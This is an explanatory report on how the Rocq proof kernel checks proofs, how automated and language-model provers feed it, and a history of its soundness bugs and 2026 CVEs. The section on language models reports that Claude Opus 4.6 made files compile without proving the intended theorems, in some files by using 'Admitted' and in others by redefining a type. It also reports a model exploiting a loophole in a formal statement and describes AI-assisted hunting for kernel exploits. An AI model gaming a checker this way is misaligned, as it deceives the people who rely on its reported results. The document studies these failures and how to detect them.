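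The kernel also restricts what a program may do with a proof. A proof of "A or B" is either a proof of A or a proof of B, and the manual's function `choice` tries to return `true` in the first case and `false` in the second. The kernel rejects it because a `match` on a proof may normally produce only another proof. Rocq deletes proofs when it extracts a program, so the extracted program could not branch on one. The restriction also matters for consistency, because the manual notes that unrestricted matching leads to a paradox when combined with impredicative definitions in `Prop`. Types such as `False`, equality and conjunction are exceptions because they have no constructor, or only one whose arguments are all proofs, so a program that matches on them never has to choose between branches.

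### Recursion and the guard condition

A function that calls itself forever can have any type whatever. Tan and Forster (2025), in *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq*, give a very short example, again with the relevant check turned off:

```
#[bypass_check(guard)]
Fixpoint boom (n : nat) : False := boom n.
```

To type a recursive function, the kernel assumes that the function has its stated type and checks the body under that assumption. Suppose `boom` is declared to take a number `n` to a proof of `False`, and its body is `boom n`. The body has the declared type under the assumption, so `boom 0` would be a proof of `False`, although no computation could produce one.

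The guard condition closes this gap by requiring one argument to decrease. Each recursive call must receive, in that position, a strict subterm of the original argument, meaning a part left after removing at least one constructor. In `add`, the `match` matches `x` with `S x'`, and the recursive call receives `x'`. In `boom`, the call receives `n` unchanged, so the kernel rejects the definition.

The kernel's termination check is syntactic and can reject functions that do terminate. In the Rocq manual's `wrongplus` example, the first argument is declared as decreasing, but only the second gets smaller. The function always terminates, but the kernel rejects it until the user names the second argument instead.

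If the kernel recognised only direct calls on variables from a `match`, users would lose many ordinary programs. Consider a form of division by repeated subtraction, adapted from Tan and Forster's slides:

```
Fixpoint minus (x y : nat) {struct x} : nat :=
  match x with
  | O => x
  | S x' =>
      match y with
      | O => x
      | S y' => minus x' y'
      end
  end.
```

Fixpoint div (p q : nat) {struct p} : nat :=
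  match p with
  | O => O
  | S p' => S (div (minus p' q) q)
  end.
```

The recursive call in `div` receives `minus p' q`, which is not a variable from the `match`, so the kernel inspects the body of `minus`. Each branch returns either the first argument or a part of it. `minus p' q` is therefore `p'` or a part of `p'`, and `p'` is a strict subterm of `p`, so the kernel accepts the call. If the first branch of `minus` returned `O` instead of `x`, the function would compute the same results, because `x` is `O` in that branch. But the kernel would reject `div`, even though only `minus` had changed, because the constant `O` does not pass the test as a subterm of `x`.

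Sometimes the recursive call becomes visible only after computation. In an example from Boutillier, here in Rocq's notation, a function passes itself to a helper. Despite its name, `div2` returns `O` for every input, but only the pattern of its calls matters here:

```
Definition app_pred (f : nat -> nat) (x : nat) : nat :=
  match x with
  | O => O
  | S n => f n
  end.
```

Fixpoint div2 (x : nat) : nat :=
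  match x with
  | O => O
  | S n => app_pred div2 n
  end.
```

In the body of `div2`, the recursive occurrence has no argument next to it for the kernel to check. After unfolding `app_pred`, the kernel finds a call to `div2` on a number two constructors smaller than `x`.

However, reduction during the check can also erase an invalid recursive call. Boutillier gives the example of a function `f` whose body applies a constant function to `f 0`. One reduction step removes `f 0`, so the version of the checker he describes accepted the definition, even though an evaluator that computes arguments first would loop on it. According to Tan and Forster, Hugo Herbelin changed the checker in 2022 to also examine the parts that reduction would erase.

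Boutillier's own extension concerns data types that record a size, such as a list whose type includes its length. A function that walks through two such lists of equal length often has a `match` on the first list that returns a function, which is then applied to the second list. Rocq generates code in this form when it translates the user's pattern matching, but the kernel used to reject that code if it was recursive. The extension passes information about subterms from the outer argument through the `match` to the function inside. Boutillier described the implementation but left the proof that all accepted programs terminate for future work. The rule later turned out to be incompatible with a common axiom, and Maxime Dénès restricted it in 2014.

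Over 30 years, different authors have expanded the guard checker to about 1,000 lines of OCaml, which Tan and Forster call "unspecified, unexplained". It seems to be the part of the kernel where the written theory and the running program differ most. The manual explains the main rules for subterms, but users depend on many refinements beyond them.

There are other ways to guarantee termination. Lean's kernel supports recursion only through induction principles like `nat_ind`, so Lean translates recursive functions into them before the kernel checks the result. This makes the theory simpler, but Tan and Forster point out that it also makes program extraction harder to prove correct, because Lean compiles the original function and not the translated one. Another approach records bounds on the size of data in the types. When Chan, Li and Bowman tried this in Rocq in 2019, the time to compile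 the standard library rose by as much as 5 to 15 times. A syntactic test is much faster, which helps explain why Rocq has kept it.

### Modules and polymorphic definitions

Modules let a user prove something once for many structures. A module type lists the components that a module has to provide:

```
Module Type Order.
  Parameter t : Type.
  Parameter le : t -> t -> Prop.
  Axiom le_refl : forall x : t, le x x.
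End Order.
```

A functor is a module that takes another module as its argument. A library author can write a sorting functor for any module of type `Order`, prove it correct once and apply it to numbers, dates or strings. Although `le_refl` is declared with the keyword `Axiom`, applying the functor to a complete module adds no unproved assumption, because that module must contain a proof of `le_refl`. If the module defines `t` as `nat` and `le` as the usual order on numbers, the kernel checks that its `le_refl` proves `forall x : nat, x <= x`. The kernel then substitutes the module's components for the parameters throughout the functor. The kernel code that does this is written in OCaml, so it adds no other language to the trusted base, but the substitution must not corrupt names or definitions anywhere in the kernel's data.

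Universe polymorphism addresses a side effect of the global constraint graph. Levels normally belong to the whole development, so two libraries that each load without trouble can fail together if their constraints form a forbidden cycle. Even a single definition can be awkward to reuse:

```
Definition pid (A : Type) (a : A) := a.
Fail Definition self := pid _ pid.
```

The identity function `pid` works for every type in `Type(i)`. Its own type quantifies over `Type(i)` and is one level higher, so `pid` can't take itself as an argument. If the user declares `pid` polymorphic, each use gets its own levels, so the `pid` being applied can be one level above the `pid` it takes as an argument. But the kernel then has to store level variables and constraints with the definition and check the constraints again at each use.

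Template polymorphism gives a similar freedom, but only to inductive types, and the user doesn't have to declare it. For example, the library defines `option A`, the type of an optional value of type `A`, for any `A` in `Type`. Rocq works out the level of `option nat` from its parameter and places it in `Set`, whereas without this rule it might have to sit at the level of the definition. The Rocq Prover manual argues that the rule adds no logical strength, because one could replace every use with a separate copy of the type at the right level. That argument supports the rule, but the kernel code that decides when the rule applies must also be correct. Both kinds of polymorphism are written in OCaml and add no compiler or C code.

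### Primitive integers, floats and arrays

The number one million in `nat` consists of a million copies of `S`. This makes proofs by induction simple but arithmetic very slow. Rocq therefore also offers 63-bit integers, floating-point numbers and arrays. The kernel computes on the integers with machine operations. The arrays are persistent, so updating one gives a new array and leaves the old one unchanged for any term that still refers to it.

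The machine operations have no Gallina definitions for the kernel to unfold, so the library supplies axioms for reasoning about them. One axiom, `eqb_correct` in the Rocq Prover documentation on primitive integers, states that if the machine's equality test returns `true` for `i` and `j`, then `i = j`. For floats, an axiom relates machine multiplication to a multiplication function written in Gallina. The command `Print Assumptions` lists any of these axioms that a theorem depends on.

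If an operation gave a result that contradicted its axiom, the computation and the axiom together could yield a proof of `False`. The trusted base therefore includes the agreement between operations and their axioms. For floats, it also includes the processor, since the fast evaluators use the processor's floating-point operations and assume that these follow the IEEE 754 standard, according to the Rocq Prover manual. Coq's *Primitive objects* documents that the fast evaluators also have special rules for arrays, and that users have to trust the axioms about them.

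### The fast evaluators: vm_compute and native_compute

Some proofs consist mostly of calculation. A user may write a program that tests many cases, prove the program correct, and have the kernel run it. The default conversion method suits terms that need a little reduction in many places, but it can be far too slow for a long calculation. Rocq has two faster evaluators for this work.

`vm_compute` translates terms into bytecode and executes it on a virtual machine written in C. A proof that uses `vm_compute` therefore relies on the correctness of both the translation and the C code. A memory error in the C code can corrupt data in ways that OCaml's type system would normally prevent.

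`native_compute` translates terms into OCaml source code, calls the OCaml compiler and runs the resulting machine code. This saves time on the longest calculations, where compilation time is small by comparison. As Sozeau notes, it also puts the whole OCaml compiler into the trusted base. Ordinary proofs already depend on the compiler having compiled the kernel correctly, but thousands of users have run that kernel. With `native_compute`, the compiler must also correctly compile new code for each calculation, and the form of that code depends on the user's terms.

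The proof term records which evaluator to use. A cast, which is an annotation giving a term's expected type, specifies the method the kernel uses for the comparison at that point. Sozeau points out that in theory the cast doesn't affect whether the term has the type. Someone who doesn't trust the C code or the compiler could remove the casts and check the proof with the default method, but for a proof with a long calculation that check might never finish in practice.

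## How unverified proof search delivers checkable evidence

Because the kernel checks every finished term, a fault in a search program can waste time or miss a proof, but it cannot by itself produce a false theorem. CoqHammer, a plugin that passes Coq goals to external automatic provers, relies on this check. In *Hammer for Coq*, Czajka and Kaliszyk (2018) say that their translation into the provers' logic is unsound. It drops the universe constraints, for example, so a translated problem can be contradictory. They consider the provers too weak to exploit that contradiction, but they warn that a prover may derive one quite easily if the problem includes functional extensionality, the axiom that two functions are equal if they agree on every input. Such a derivation cannot establish a false theorem, because CoqHammer has to prove every result again in Coq's logic. Leaving out some of the type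 information also made the provers slightly more successful.

This argument assumes that a search program can affect the kernel only by passing it a term, but the two run in the same process. In the Rocq forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, one contributor reports that a sufficiently strange term can cause the type inference code to corrupt memory shared with the kernel. Another expects `rocqchk`, a separate program that rechecks compiled files without loading plugins, to be safe from this.

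### Tactics and terms with holes

During a proof, Rocq keeps an incomplete proof term with a hole for each open goal. Every hole has a type, which is the statement still to prove, and a list of the variables and hypotheses that its filling may use. A tactic fills a hole with a term that may contain new holes. The command `Show Proof` prints the incomplete term at any point. In the proof of `n + 0 = n`, slightly simplified, it grows like this:

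```
intro n.        fun n => ?Goal
induction n.    fun n => nat_ind (fun k => k + 0 = k)
                           ?Base (fun m IH => ?Step) n
reflexivity.    fun n => nat_ind (fun k => k + 0 = k)
                           eq_refl (fun m IH => ?Step) n
```

The hole `?Step` has type `S m + 0 = S m`, and the term that fills it may use the hypothesis `IH`. Once every hole is filled, `Qed` sends the whole term to the kernel.

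Tactics do a lot of checking themselves, since users want to hear about a mistake at once, but they leave some tests to the end. The tactic `fix` starts a proof by recursion and adds the whole statement to the hypotheses straight away:

```
Goal forall n : nat, False.
Proof.
  fix IH 1.
  intro n.
  exact (IH n).
Fail Qed.
Abort.
```

The last tactic uses the statement to prove itself, and no goals remain. The finished term is the function `boom` from the previous section under another name, and the kernel rejects it at `Qed` because it fails the guard condition. A user can run the same check earlier with the command `Guarded`.

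### Proof by reflection and linear arithmetic

A tactic can prove an arithmetic fact with hundreds of small rewriting steps, but the resulting proof term is long. With proof by reflection, the user writes a checking program in Gallina, proves in Rocq that its positive results are always correct, and lets the kernel run it. The checker adds nothing to the trusted base because the kernel has checked the proof that it is correct. *Fast Reflexive Arithmetic Tactics the Linear Case and Beyond* (Besson, 2007) applied this method to arithmetic, and Rocq's micromega tactics, including `lia` and `lra`, use it today.

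Suppose that x is at least 3, y is at least 2, and x + y is at most 4. To show that this is impossible, first rewrite each condition as a comparison with zero:

- x − 3 ≥ 0
- y − 2 ≥ 0
- 4 − x − y ≥ 0

Multiplying each line by 1 and adding the results cancels x and y and leaves −3 − 2 + 4 = −1. So the three conditions imply −1 ≥ 0, which is false. The multipliers 1, 1, 1 are a certificate of the contradiction. They are easy to guess here, but with fifty inequalities, finding them takes a linear programming algorithm. Checking a certificate takes only multiplication and addition, however many inequalities there are.

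A simplified checker for two variables fits in a few lines:

```
From Stdlib Require Import ZArith List.
Import ListNotations.
Open Scope Z_scope.

(* Lin a b c stands for a*x + b*y + c >= 0 *)
Inductive lin := Lin (a b c : Z).

Definition holds (x y : Z) (p : lin) : Prop :=
  let (a, b, c) := p in a * x + b * y + c >= 0.

Fixpoint add_up (ps : list lin) (ws : list nat) : lin :=
  match ps, ws with
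  | Lin a b c :: ps', w :: ws' =>
      let k := Z.of_nat w in
      let (a', b', c') := add_up ps' ws' in
      Lin (k * a + a') (k * b + b') (k * c + c')
  | _, _ => Lin 0 0 0
  end.

Definition check (ps : list lin) (ws : list nat) : bool :=
  let (a, b, c) := add_up ps ws in
  if a =? 0 then if b =? 0 then c <? 0 else false else false.
```

`add_up` multiplies each inequality by its multiplier and adds the results. `check` returns `true` if both variables have cancelled and the remaining constant is negative. An induction on the list of inequalities then proves, once and for all, a theorem with this statement:

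```
check_sound : forall ps ws, check ps ws = true ->
  forall x y, Forall (holds x y) ps -> False
```

In words, if the check succeeds, no x and y satisfy all the inequalities. The refutation of the three conditions is now a single term:

```
check_sound [Lin 1 0 (-3); Lin 0 1 (-2); Lin (-1) (-1) 4]
            [1; 1; 1]%nat
            eq_refl
```

Its last argument must be a proof that `check` returns `true` for these lists. The kernel runs `check`, obtains `true`, and accepts `eq_refl` as a proof of `true = true`. If a faulty search returned the multipliers 1, 1, 2 instead, the sum would be 3 − x − y, which still contains variables. `check` would then return `false`, and the kernel would reject `eq_refl` as a proof of `false = true`.

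A mistake in the checker itself would show up earlier, when its author tried to prove `check_sound`. If `check` allowed negative multipliers, it could "refute" the true inequality 1 ≥ 0 by multiplying it by −1. `check_sound` would then be false, and the proof could not be completed. The multipliers have type `nat` to prevent this.

Rocq's real tactics also have to turn the user's goal into data that the checker can read. Untrusted OCaml code does this translation. The data records the left side, the comparison sign and the right side of each inequality, and a function written in Gallina turns it back into a statement. The kernel confirms by conversion that this statement is the user's goal, so a mistranslation causes an error and nothing worse. The Rocq Prover manual prints a complete example, in which `lra` proves that x + 2y ≤ 4 and 2x + y ≤ 4 imply x + y < 3. The tactic assumes the opposite,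 x + y − 3 ≥ 0, and finds the multipliers 1, 1 and 3:

(4 − x − 2y) + (4 − 2x − y) + 3(x + y − 3) = −1

The stored proof consists of the encoded goal, the table of variables, the certificate, and one use of the theorem `QTautoChecker_sound`, the counterpart of `check_sound`.

Multipliers alone cannot refute every unsatisfiable set of integer constraints. The equation 2x = 1 has no integer solution, but x = 1/2 satisfies it, so combining constraints with multipliers cannot produce the contradiction −1 ≥ 0. The tactic `lia` therefore also uses cutting planes, steps that round a bound to the next integer. It rounds x ≥ 1/2 up to x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 1/2 down to x ≤ 0. Adding x − 1 ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0 then gives −1 ≥ 0.

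To handle products of variables, the tactic `psatz` calls CSDP, an external program that computes with approximate numbers. To refute −x² ≥ 0 together with x − 1 ≥ 0, the search returns the expression 2(x − 1) + (x − 1)² − x², and exact algebra confirms that it equals −1. According to the manual, the approximate search may miss a refutation. But rounding errors cannot make Rocq accept a false theorem, because the check uses exact arithmetic.

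### Hammers and SMT solvers

Micromega's certificates work only for arithmetic, whereas a hammer tries to prove any goal by combining lemmas already in the library. CoqHammer ranks the available lemmas by how useful they look, translates up to 1,024 of them and the goal into first-order logic, and runs the provers Vampire, E and Z3. If one of them succeeds, CoqHammer keeps only the names of the lemmas and definitions used in its proof. A search tactic inside Coq then uses them to prove the goal again.

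This second search can fail even if the external proof was correct. The external provers reason classically, while CoqHammer's tactic uses only Coq's constructive logic, so it cannot reproduce a proof that needs the law of excluded middle. It also fails on proofs that are too deep or require too much equational rewriting. When the search succeeds, the user replaces the call to `hammer` with the tactic that worked. *Concrete Semantics with Coq and CoqHammer* (2018) points out that this tactic needs neither the external provers nor a time limit, so the file will compile on any machine.

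Sledgehammer, the corresponding tool in Isabelle, translates the machine's proof into Isabelle text. *A Verified SAT Solver Framework with Learn, Forget, Restart, and Incrementality* reports using it dozens of times a day. For a basic fact about the sizes of finite multisets, it took less than 30 seconds to return a short proof that passed ten named library lemmas to `metis`, a prover built into Isabelle. `metis` has to repeat the reasoning through Isabelle's kernel.

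An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines propositional logic with reasoning about equality, arithmetic and similar theories. Some solvers can write out a trace of how they reached an answer. SMTCoq reads these traces and checks them by reflection. Czajka and Kaliszyk describe it as a set of small checkers for different kinds of step, such as rewriting a formula in a normal form or drawing conclusions from a set of equations. SMTCoq doesn't need to search for the proof again, so it avoids the risk in CoqHammer that a second search will fail to recover a proof already found. But it handles only goals in the part of Coq's language that the solver also supports.

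In a test on Coq's standard library, CoqHammer proved 40.8 per cent of the theorems in about 40 seconds each on eight processors, with access only to the lemmas that came before each theorem. The survey *QED at Large* (2020) gives 40 per cent for HOL Light and up to 70 per cent for Isabelle/HOL. Czajka and Kaliszyk put the best hammers at 40 to 50 per cent of whole theorems and over 70 per cent of the subgoals inside proofs, so the success rate depends heavily on which of the two is counted. *QED at Large* adds that these tests use finished libraries, whose developers have already found the right formulation of every lemma. In a project that is still changing, users often have to reformulate a goal before a hammer can prove it, and a hammer that fails gives them no hint how to do so.

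Search programs that work differently tend to prove different theorems. The program in *Tactic Learning and Proving for the Coq Proof Assistant* (2020) learns from earlier proofs which tactic to try next. In one comparison, it proved 39.4 per cent of the lemmas and CoqHammer proved 42.9 per cent. Together they proved 56.7 per cent, so users gain by running both. Both the hammers and the language models of the time did very poorly on harder mathematics. *PutnamBench* (2024), a collection of problems from a difficult American undergraduate competition, reports that CoqHammer solved none of them and that all the systems tested, across three proof assistants, solved six in total.

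### Language models and the kernel's verdict

A language model can write a proof script as it writes any other text, and much of what it writes is wrong. Every system that pairs a model with a proof assistant uses the assistant's verdict as a filter. Many also use it as a reward in reinforcement learning: the model writes candidate proofs for a large set of statements, the proof assistant checks them, and training makes the model more likely to produce proofs like those that passed. No human has to grade anything, and a persuasive but wrong argument earns nothing. (Training can also reward a model for exploiting a fault in the checker.)

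AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, made the method famous. In 2024, it and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how they trained AlphaProof with Lean. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* record how quickly other systems overtook it. On the Lean version of PutnamBench, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 49 of 658 problems in April 2025, Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 86 in August, and Aleph proved 668 of 672 in January 2026. The notes advise readers to ask how many attempts a system had at each problem. The number of attempts affects what readers can infer about the system from its score, but not whether its proofs are correct.

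Those systems all work in Lean, and there is far less Rocq code for a model to learn from. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP*, Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues (2026) gave the general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.6 the twelve problems of the 2025 competition, on a machine without web access. It proved ten. In one case it first exploited a loophole in the formal statement and later proved a corrected version. The model wrote a complete file, compiled it, read the error messages and tried again. About half of all compilations failed. The run used 17.7 hours of computing, 141 subordinate agents and 1.9 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), and cost about $1,760. About 800 million of the tokens went to the two problems it never solved. The failed attempts added to these totals but did not end up in the finished proofs.

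An earlier test by the same team shows that a file can compile without proving the intended theorem. With only the Rocq compiler as a tool, the model produced correct proofs for 198 of the 244 theorems in miniF2F-Rocq, a set of school-competition problems. Another 20 files compiled but did not contain a valid proof. In 14 of them, the model had used `Admitted`, a command that stores a statement as an axiom, and in the other 6 it had redefined a type so that the theorem stated something else. The kernel worked correctly in both cases. The team then built a tool that puts the model's work in a separate module, tries to derive the original statement from it, and compares the axioms used with a list of permitted ones.

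Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge (2026), in *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface*, improved only the untrusted part. They had one model design better tools for other models to use with Rocq, keeping a new feature only if it helped in tests. On miniF2F-Rocq, with 300 seconds per problem, the models proved these shares of the theorems:

| Model | Compiler only | Existing tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|---|
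| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17% | 33% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 72% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 72% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 54% | 80% | 88% |

For a while, a bug made one of the new tools report a goal as closed when a tactic had made no progress. The final test recompiled each file in a clean directory and listed its axioms, so such a false report could not count as a proof.

Verifying programs is still much harder for these systems than solving competition problems. Zhang, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Planning to Hammer*, asked GPT-5.2 eight times for a complete proof of a lemma about graphs. All eight attempts had the right overall plan, but Rocq rejected them all. Every attempt used lemmas that didn't exist, and seven misread the sign `<=`, which stood for a different order in that project. The team's system, Quarry, has the model write only plans, each consisting of smaller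 lemmas and a script that derives the theorem from them. Rocq checks the script with the lemmas temporarily admitted. Quarry then uses a simple formula to estimate which plan has the easiest lemmas, CoqHammer tries to prove them, and the model splits up any it can't prove. The graph lemma took twelve subgoals.

With ten minutes per theorem, Quarry proved 55 per cent of a mixed set of Rocq theorems, 52 per cent of a set about graph algorithms, and 16 per cent of a set translated from verified Rust programs. On the same sets, CoqHammer alone proved 19, 22 and 0 per cent, and Quarry without CoqHammer proved 41, 23 and 9 per cent. The combination does better because CoqHammer, which cannot plan a proof, can handle the details that the model gets wrong after planning well. Judging by the result on the Rust set, most software is still beyond Quarry's reach.

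The largest test of this pattern so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude's help. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that nobody could read it all. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof a day later. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), all 175,187 modules passed Lean's kernel, and the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for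 a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### Proof size, checking time and the evaluator

Alpöge and Claude worked for months, and others checked the result in about a day. Checking usually takes less work than searching, but it is repeated whenever someone rebuilds the library, while the search happens only once. Tools therefore try to store the result of a search in a form that is quick to check. CoqHammer's users keep the reconstruction tactic, and `lia` and `psatz` save their results in cache files. An AI agent that makes thousands of attempts can also postpone the full check. Viennot and colleagues measured 266 milliseconds to compile a whole file and about 1 millisecond to run one step in an open session, so their agents explore in the session and compile at the end.

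A short script can produce a large term. Coq's library defines a character as one of 256 cases, and a proof about all characters may read `destruct c; auto`, which means "split into cases and solve each one automatically". *Tactic Learning and Proving for the Coq Proof Assistant* counts 257 tactic executions for that line. The kernel has to check the term for every case.

Reflection avoids such terms by replacing recorded steps with computation. The certificate for the three inequalities would be three small numbers even if the algebra behind it filled a page. But the kernel has to do that algebra each time it checks the proof. To speed this up, `lra` produces a term containing a cast that makes the kernel use `vm_compute`. Anyone who calls `lra` therefore depends on the C code of `vm_compute`, even if they never invoke it themselves.

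## Soundness bugs found in the Rocq kernel

The argument for trusting a checked proof assumes that the kernel implements its logic correctly. Rocq's developers record cases where it didn't in *critical-bugs.md*, a public list of critical bugs found since Coq 8.0, usually with the affected versions, the finder's name and a pointer to a demonstration. The edition for version 8.20 has 56 entries: 49 fixed bugs, 6 unfixed ones, and 1 that the developers consider probably impossible to exploit. The entries include proofs of `False`, memory errors that an attacker might be able to turn into such a proof, and clashes between the kernel's rules and an axiom in the library.

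### Which parts of the kernel failed

The developers sort the fixed bugs by component:

| Component | Fixed bugs |
|---|---|
| Typing of terms and data types | 6 |
| Modules | 5 |
| Universes | 7 |
| Primitive projections (a compact form of access to record fields) | 3 |
| Conversion, including the fast evaluators | 19 |
| Clashes with library axioms | 6 |
| Other | 3 |

Fifteen of the 19 conversion bugs affected only `vm_compute`, `native_compute` or both. Two affected only the default method, and two affected all three. One bug in `native_compute` was that it translated the Rocq names `α` and `__U03b1_` to the same OCaml name, so a user could make it treat `True` and `False` as the same thing. Gonthier found a bug in the default method, in an optimisation that shares work between parts of a term, and Bruno Barras corrected it in 2008.

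Three of the seven universe bugs concern template polymorphism, the rule that places `option nat` in `Set`. Its implementation failed to record some constraints between universe levels. The rule dates from May 2006, and the developers were still fixing such omissions in late 2019.

Enrico Tassi found one of the module bugs by running `coqchk` (now `rocqchk`) on the Mathematical Components library. Coq was not saving certain universe constraints in its compiled files, so it did not enforce them when another file loaded the module.

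The list has no separate heading for the guard condition, but five entries mention it: two under typing, two under primitive projections, and one under library axioms. These are a small share of the total, but most of the inconsistencies the developers have fixed since version 8.20 come from the guard checker.

### A substitution that skipped a local definition

One of the typing bugs affected `match` expressions on data types with a local definition in their declaration. Here is a harmless example:

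```
Inductive T : forall X : Type, let Y := X in Type :=
  make : T nat.

Definition get (t : T nat) : nat :=
  match t in T X Y return Y with make => 0 end.
```

`T` takes a type `X`, and `Y` is a second name for `X`. The `match` in `get` has return type `Y`. Since `t` has type `T nat`, the kernel must replace every `X` with `nat`, including in the definition of `Y`. `Y` then stands for `nat`, so `0` is a correct result.

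The faulty versions skipped the definition of `Y` during this substitution, which left a reference to `X` in a place where `X` no longer existed. The kernel stores each variable as a number that counts binders, so the leftover reference pointed to whatever variable was at that distance in the surrounding program, and no error occurred. If that variable was an arbitrary type `A`, the kernel gave the `match` type `A`. A function that returns a value of any type the caller names can also return a proof of `False`.

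According to Coq's list, the fault affected releases of versions 8.3 and 8.4. Hugo Herbelin found it and corrected it on 22 November 2015. At least four other entries concern variable numbers that the kernel failed to adjust, or adjusted wrongly, when it moved a term from one context to another.

### More constructors than a byte can count

The virtual machine behind `vm_compute` had a simpler fault. It confused constructors in types with more than 256 of them. OCaml's runtime marks each block of memory with a one-byte tag, and the virtual machine used this tag to record which constructor had built a value. A byte has only 256 possible values, so in a type with 257 constructors, the last one received the same tag as the first.

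A function on such a type might return `true` for the last constructor and `false` for all the others. The default method correctly computes `true` for the last constructor, but the faulty virtual machine treated that constructor as the first and computed `false`. The kernel accepted equations from either method, so a user could prove that the same expression equals both `true` and `false`, and from that prove `False`.

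The bug first appeared in version 8.1. Maxime Dénès and Pierre-Marie Pédrot found it, and Benjamin Grégoire fixed it in the spring of 2015. It never affected `coqchk` because `coqchk` doesn't include the virtual machine.

This fault arose because the way OCaml stores data limited the number of constructors. The rules of the calculus set no such limit, so studying them would not have revealed the fault. The 256-case type of characters mentioned in the previous section is just small enough to avoid it.

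### The chance of meeting a bug by accident

The developers also estimate how likely users are to run into the bugs. They enter only a question mark for the missing substitution and leave the field empty for the colliding constructors. Fourteen of the 49 fixed bugs have no rating. The developers call another fourteen low-risk or unlikely to occur by chance, in many cases because the bug requires a plugin, an unsafe option or a very unusual definition.

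For many of the other bugs, the risk depends on what the user does. Version 8.13.0 had a memory error in the virtual machine's floating-point operations. In Coq's list, the developers rate the risk as none for people who don't use those operations and high for everyone else, but they add that anyone who triggered the error by chance would probably notice, since it tends to disrupt the program's execution. Two other bugs have severe ratings with no such condition. In versions 8.10.0 to 8.10.2, any computation with the library's large integers gave wrong results on 32-bit machines, and the developers rate this risk "critical". From version 8.5 to 8.16.0, `native_compute` compared the wrong components of two function types, a risk they rate "systematic". Evidently, a bug in one of the less used evaluators could remain through eleven major versions even if it was easy to trigger.

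These ratings are the developers' judgements, not measured frequencies, but they are fairly reassuring about ordinary use. Someone who hits a soundness bug by accident is usually trying to prove something true, so the likely damage is a gap in the proof of a true theorem. To get a false theorem, the user has to try to prove a false statement, perhaps unknowingly, and make a mistake that the bug happens to let through.

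Several entries matter only against a deliberate attacker, who can choose both the statement and the bug. One of the unfixed bugs lets the kernel and `coqchk` accept false information about whether two names refer to the same object, but exploiting it takes a plugin or a hand-built compiled file. Another, fixed in version 8.19, could make `coqchk` run arbitrary code when it read a doctored file. The developers note that files produced by Coq's own compiler are fine.

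An automatic prover differs from both a careless user and an attacker. It isn't designed to deceive, but if its only objective is to get a file accepted, a proof that exploits a kernel bug meets that objective as well as a valid proof does.

### Stérin's search with Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin tested how hard it is to find soundness bugs on purpose. He used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to search for proofs of `False` in Rocq and in three checkers for Lean: the official kernel and two independent checkers, nanoda (written in Rust) and lean4lean (written in Lean). The search took about 72 hours, and the model had tips from experts.

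| Checker | Proofs of `False` |
|---|---|
| Rocq | 7 |
| Lean's official kernel | 0 |
| nanoda | 2 |
| lean4lean | 1 |

Seven proofs of `False` in about three days is a lot for Rocq, whose users, by Sozeau's account, used to report at least one a year. But Stérin cautions that the tips for Rocq were more precise, and a tip that names a suspicious part of the code can save most of the search. The count therefore doesn't show that Rocq's kernel is seven times worse than nanoda. Failing to find bugs in Lean's kernel is also only weak evidence that it has none, and bugs did come to light in Lean in July 2026.

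The experiment is better evidence about attackers than about rankings. This kind of search used to require someone who knew the kernel's source code well, but a general-purpose model given good tips can now do much of it in a few days. The experiment is weaker evidence about models that are trying to prove theorems, because Stérin's model was looking for contradictions. When Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in the tests by Baudart and colleagues, it used much easier methods, such as storing the theorem as an axiom.

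### The faults published in August 2026

The guard checker was already a known source of inconsistencies before Stérin's search. The Rocq Prover changelog for version 9.1.0, from September 2025, lists fixes for four inconsistencies in the kernel, three of them in guard checking. The checker had missed some recursive calls in arguments other than the decreasing one, checked nested `match` expressions incompletely, and reduced terms incorrectly across a recursive function. The fourth inconsistency came from functors. Another fix addressed an incompatibility between the guard checker and propositional extensionality, the axiom that two statements are equal if each implies the other.

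On 24 August 2026, faults in Rocq's kernel also began to appear as CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Three concern the guard condition and one concerns the universe check.

**CVE-2026-72703.** The guard checker sometimes has to follow an argument from one recursive function into another nested inside it. If every call inside the nested function passes the argument on unchanged, the checker can keep the information it has about that argument, such as that it is a strict subterm of the original input. *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint*, an advisory from the security company VulnCheck, explains that the checker examined only calls from a function to itself and missed calls between nested functions. When two nested functions called each other but not themselves, the checker found no calls to examine and treated all arguments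 as unchanged, although one of them could be growing. It therefore accepted a function that never terminates, which can be used to prove that some number equals its own successor.

**CVE-2026-72705.** In an earlier example, `div2` passed itself to the helper `app_pred`, and the kernel unfolded the helper to determine which number `div2` would receive. This works if the helper is not recursive. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* describes how the checker did not follow a function passed to a recursive helper. The helper could then call that function on a value that was not a subterm of the original input. This allowed a type that equals its own negation by computation, which leads to `False` much as the type `Liar` did.

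**CVE-2026-72704.** For each inductive type, the kernel keeps a record, called the recursive tree, of which parts of a value count as smaller. A program can use a proof that two types are equal to move a value from one type to the other. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that such a move could alter the recursive tree of a type's parameter and that the checker didn't examine the tree again. A second function could then use the altered tree to make a recursive call on a value that was not smaller.

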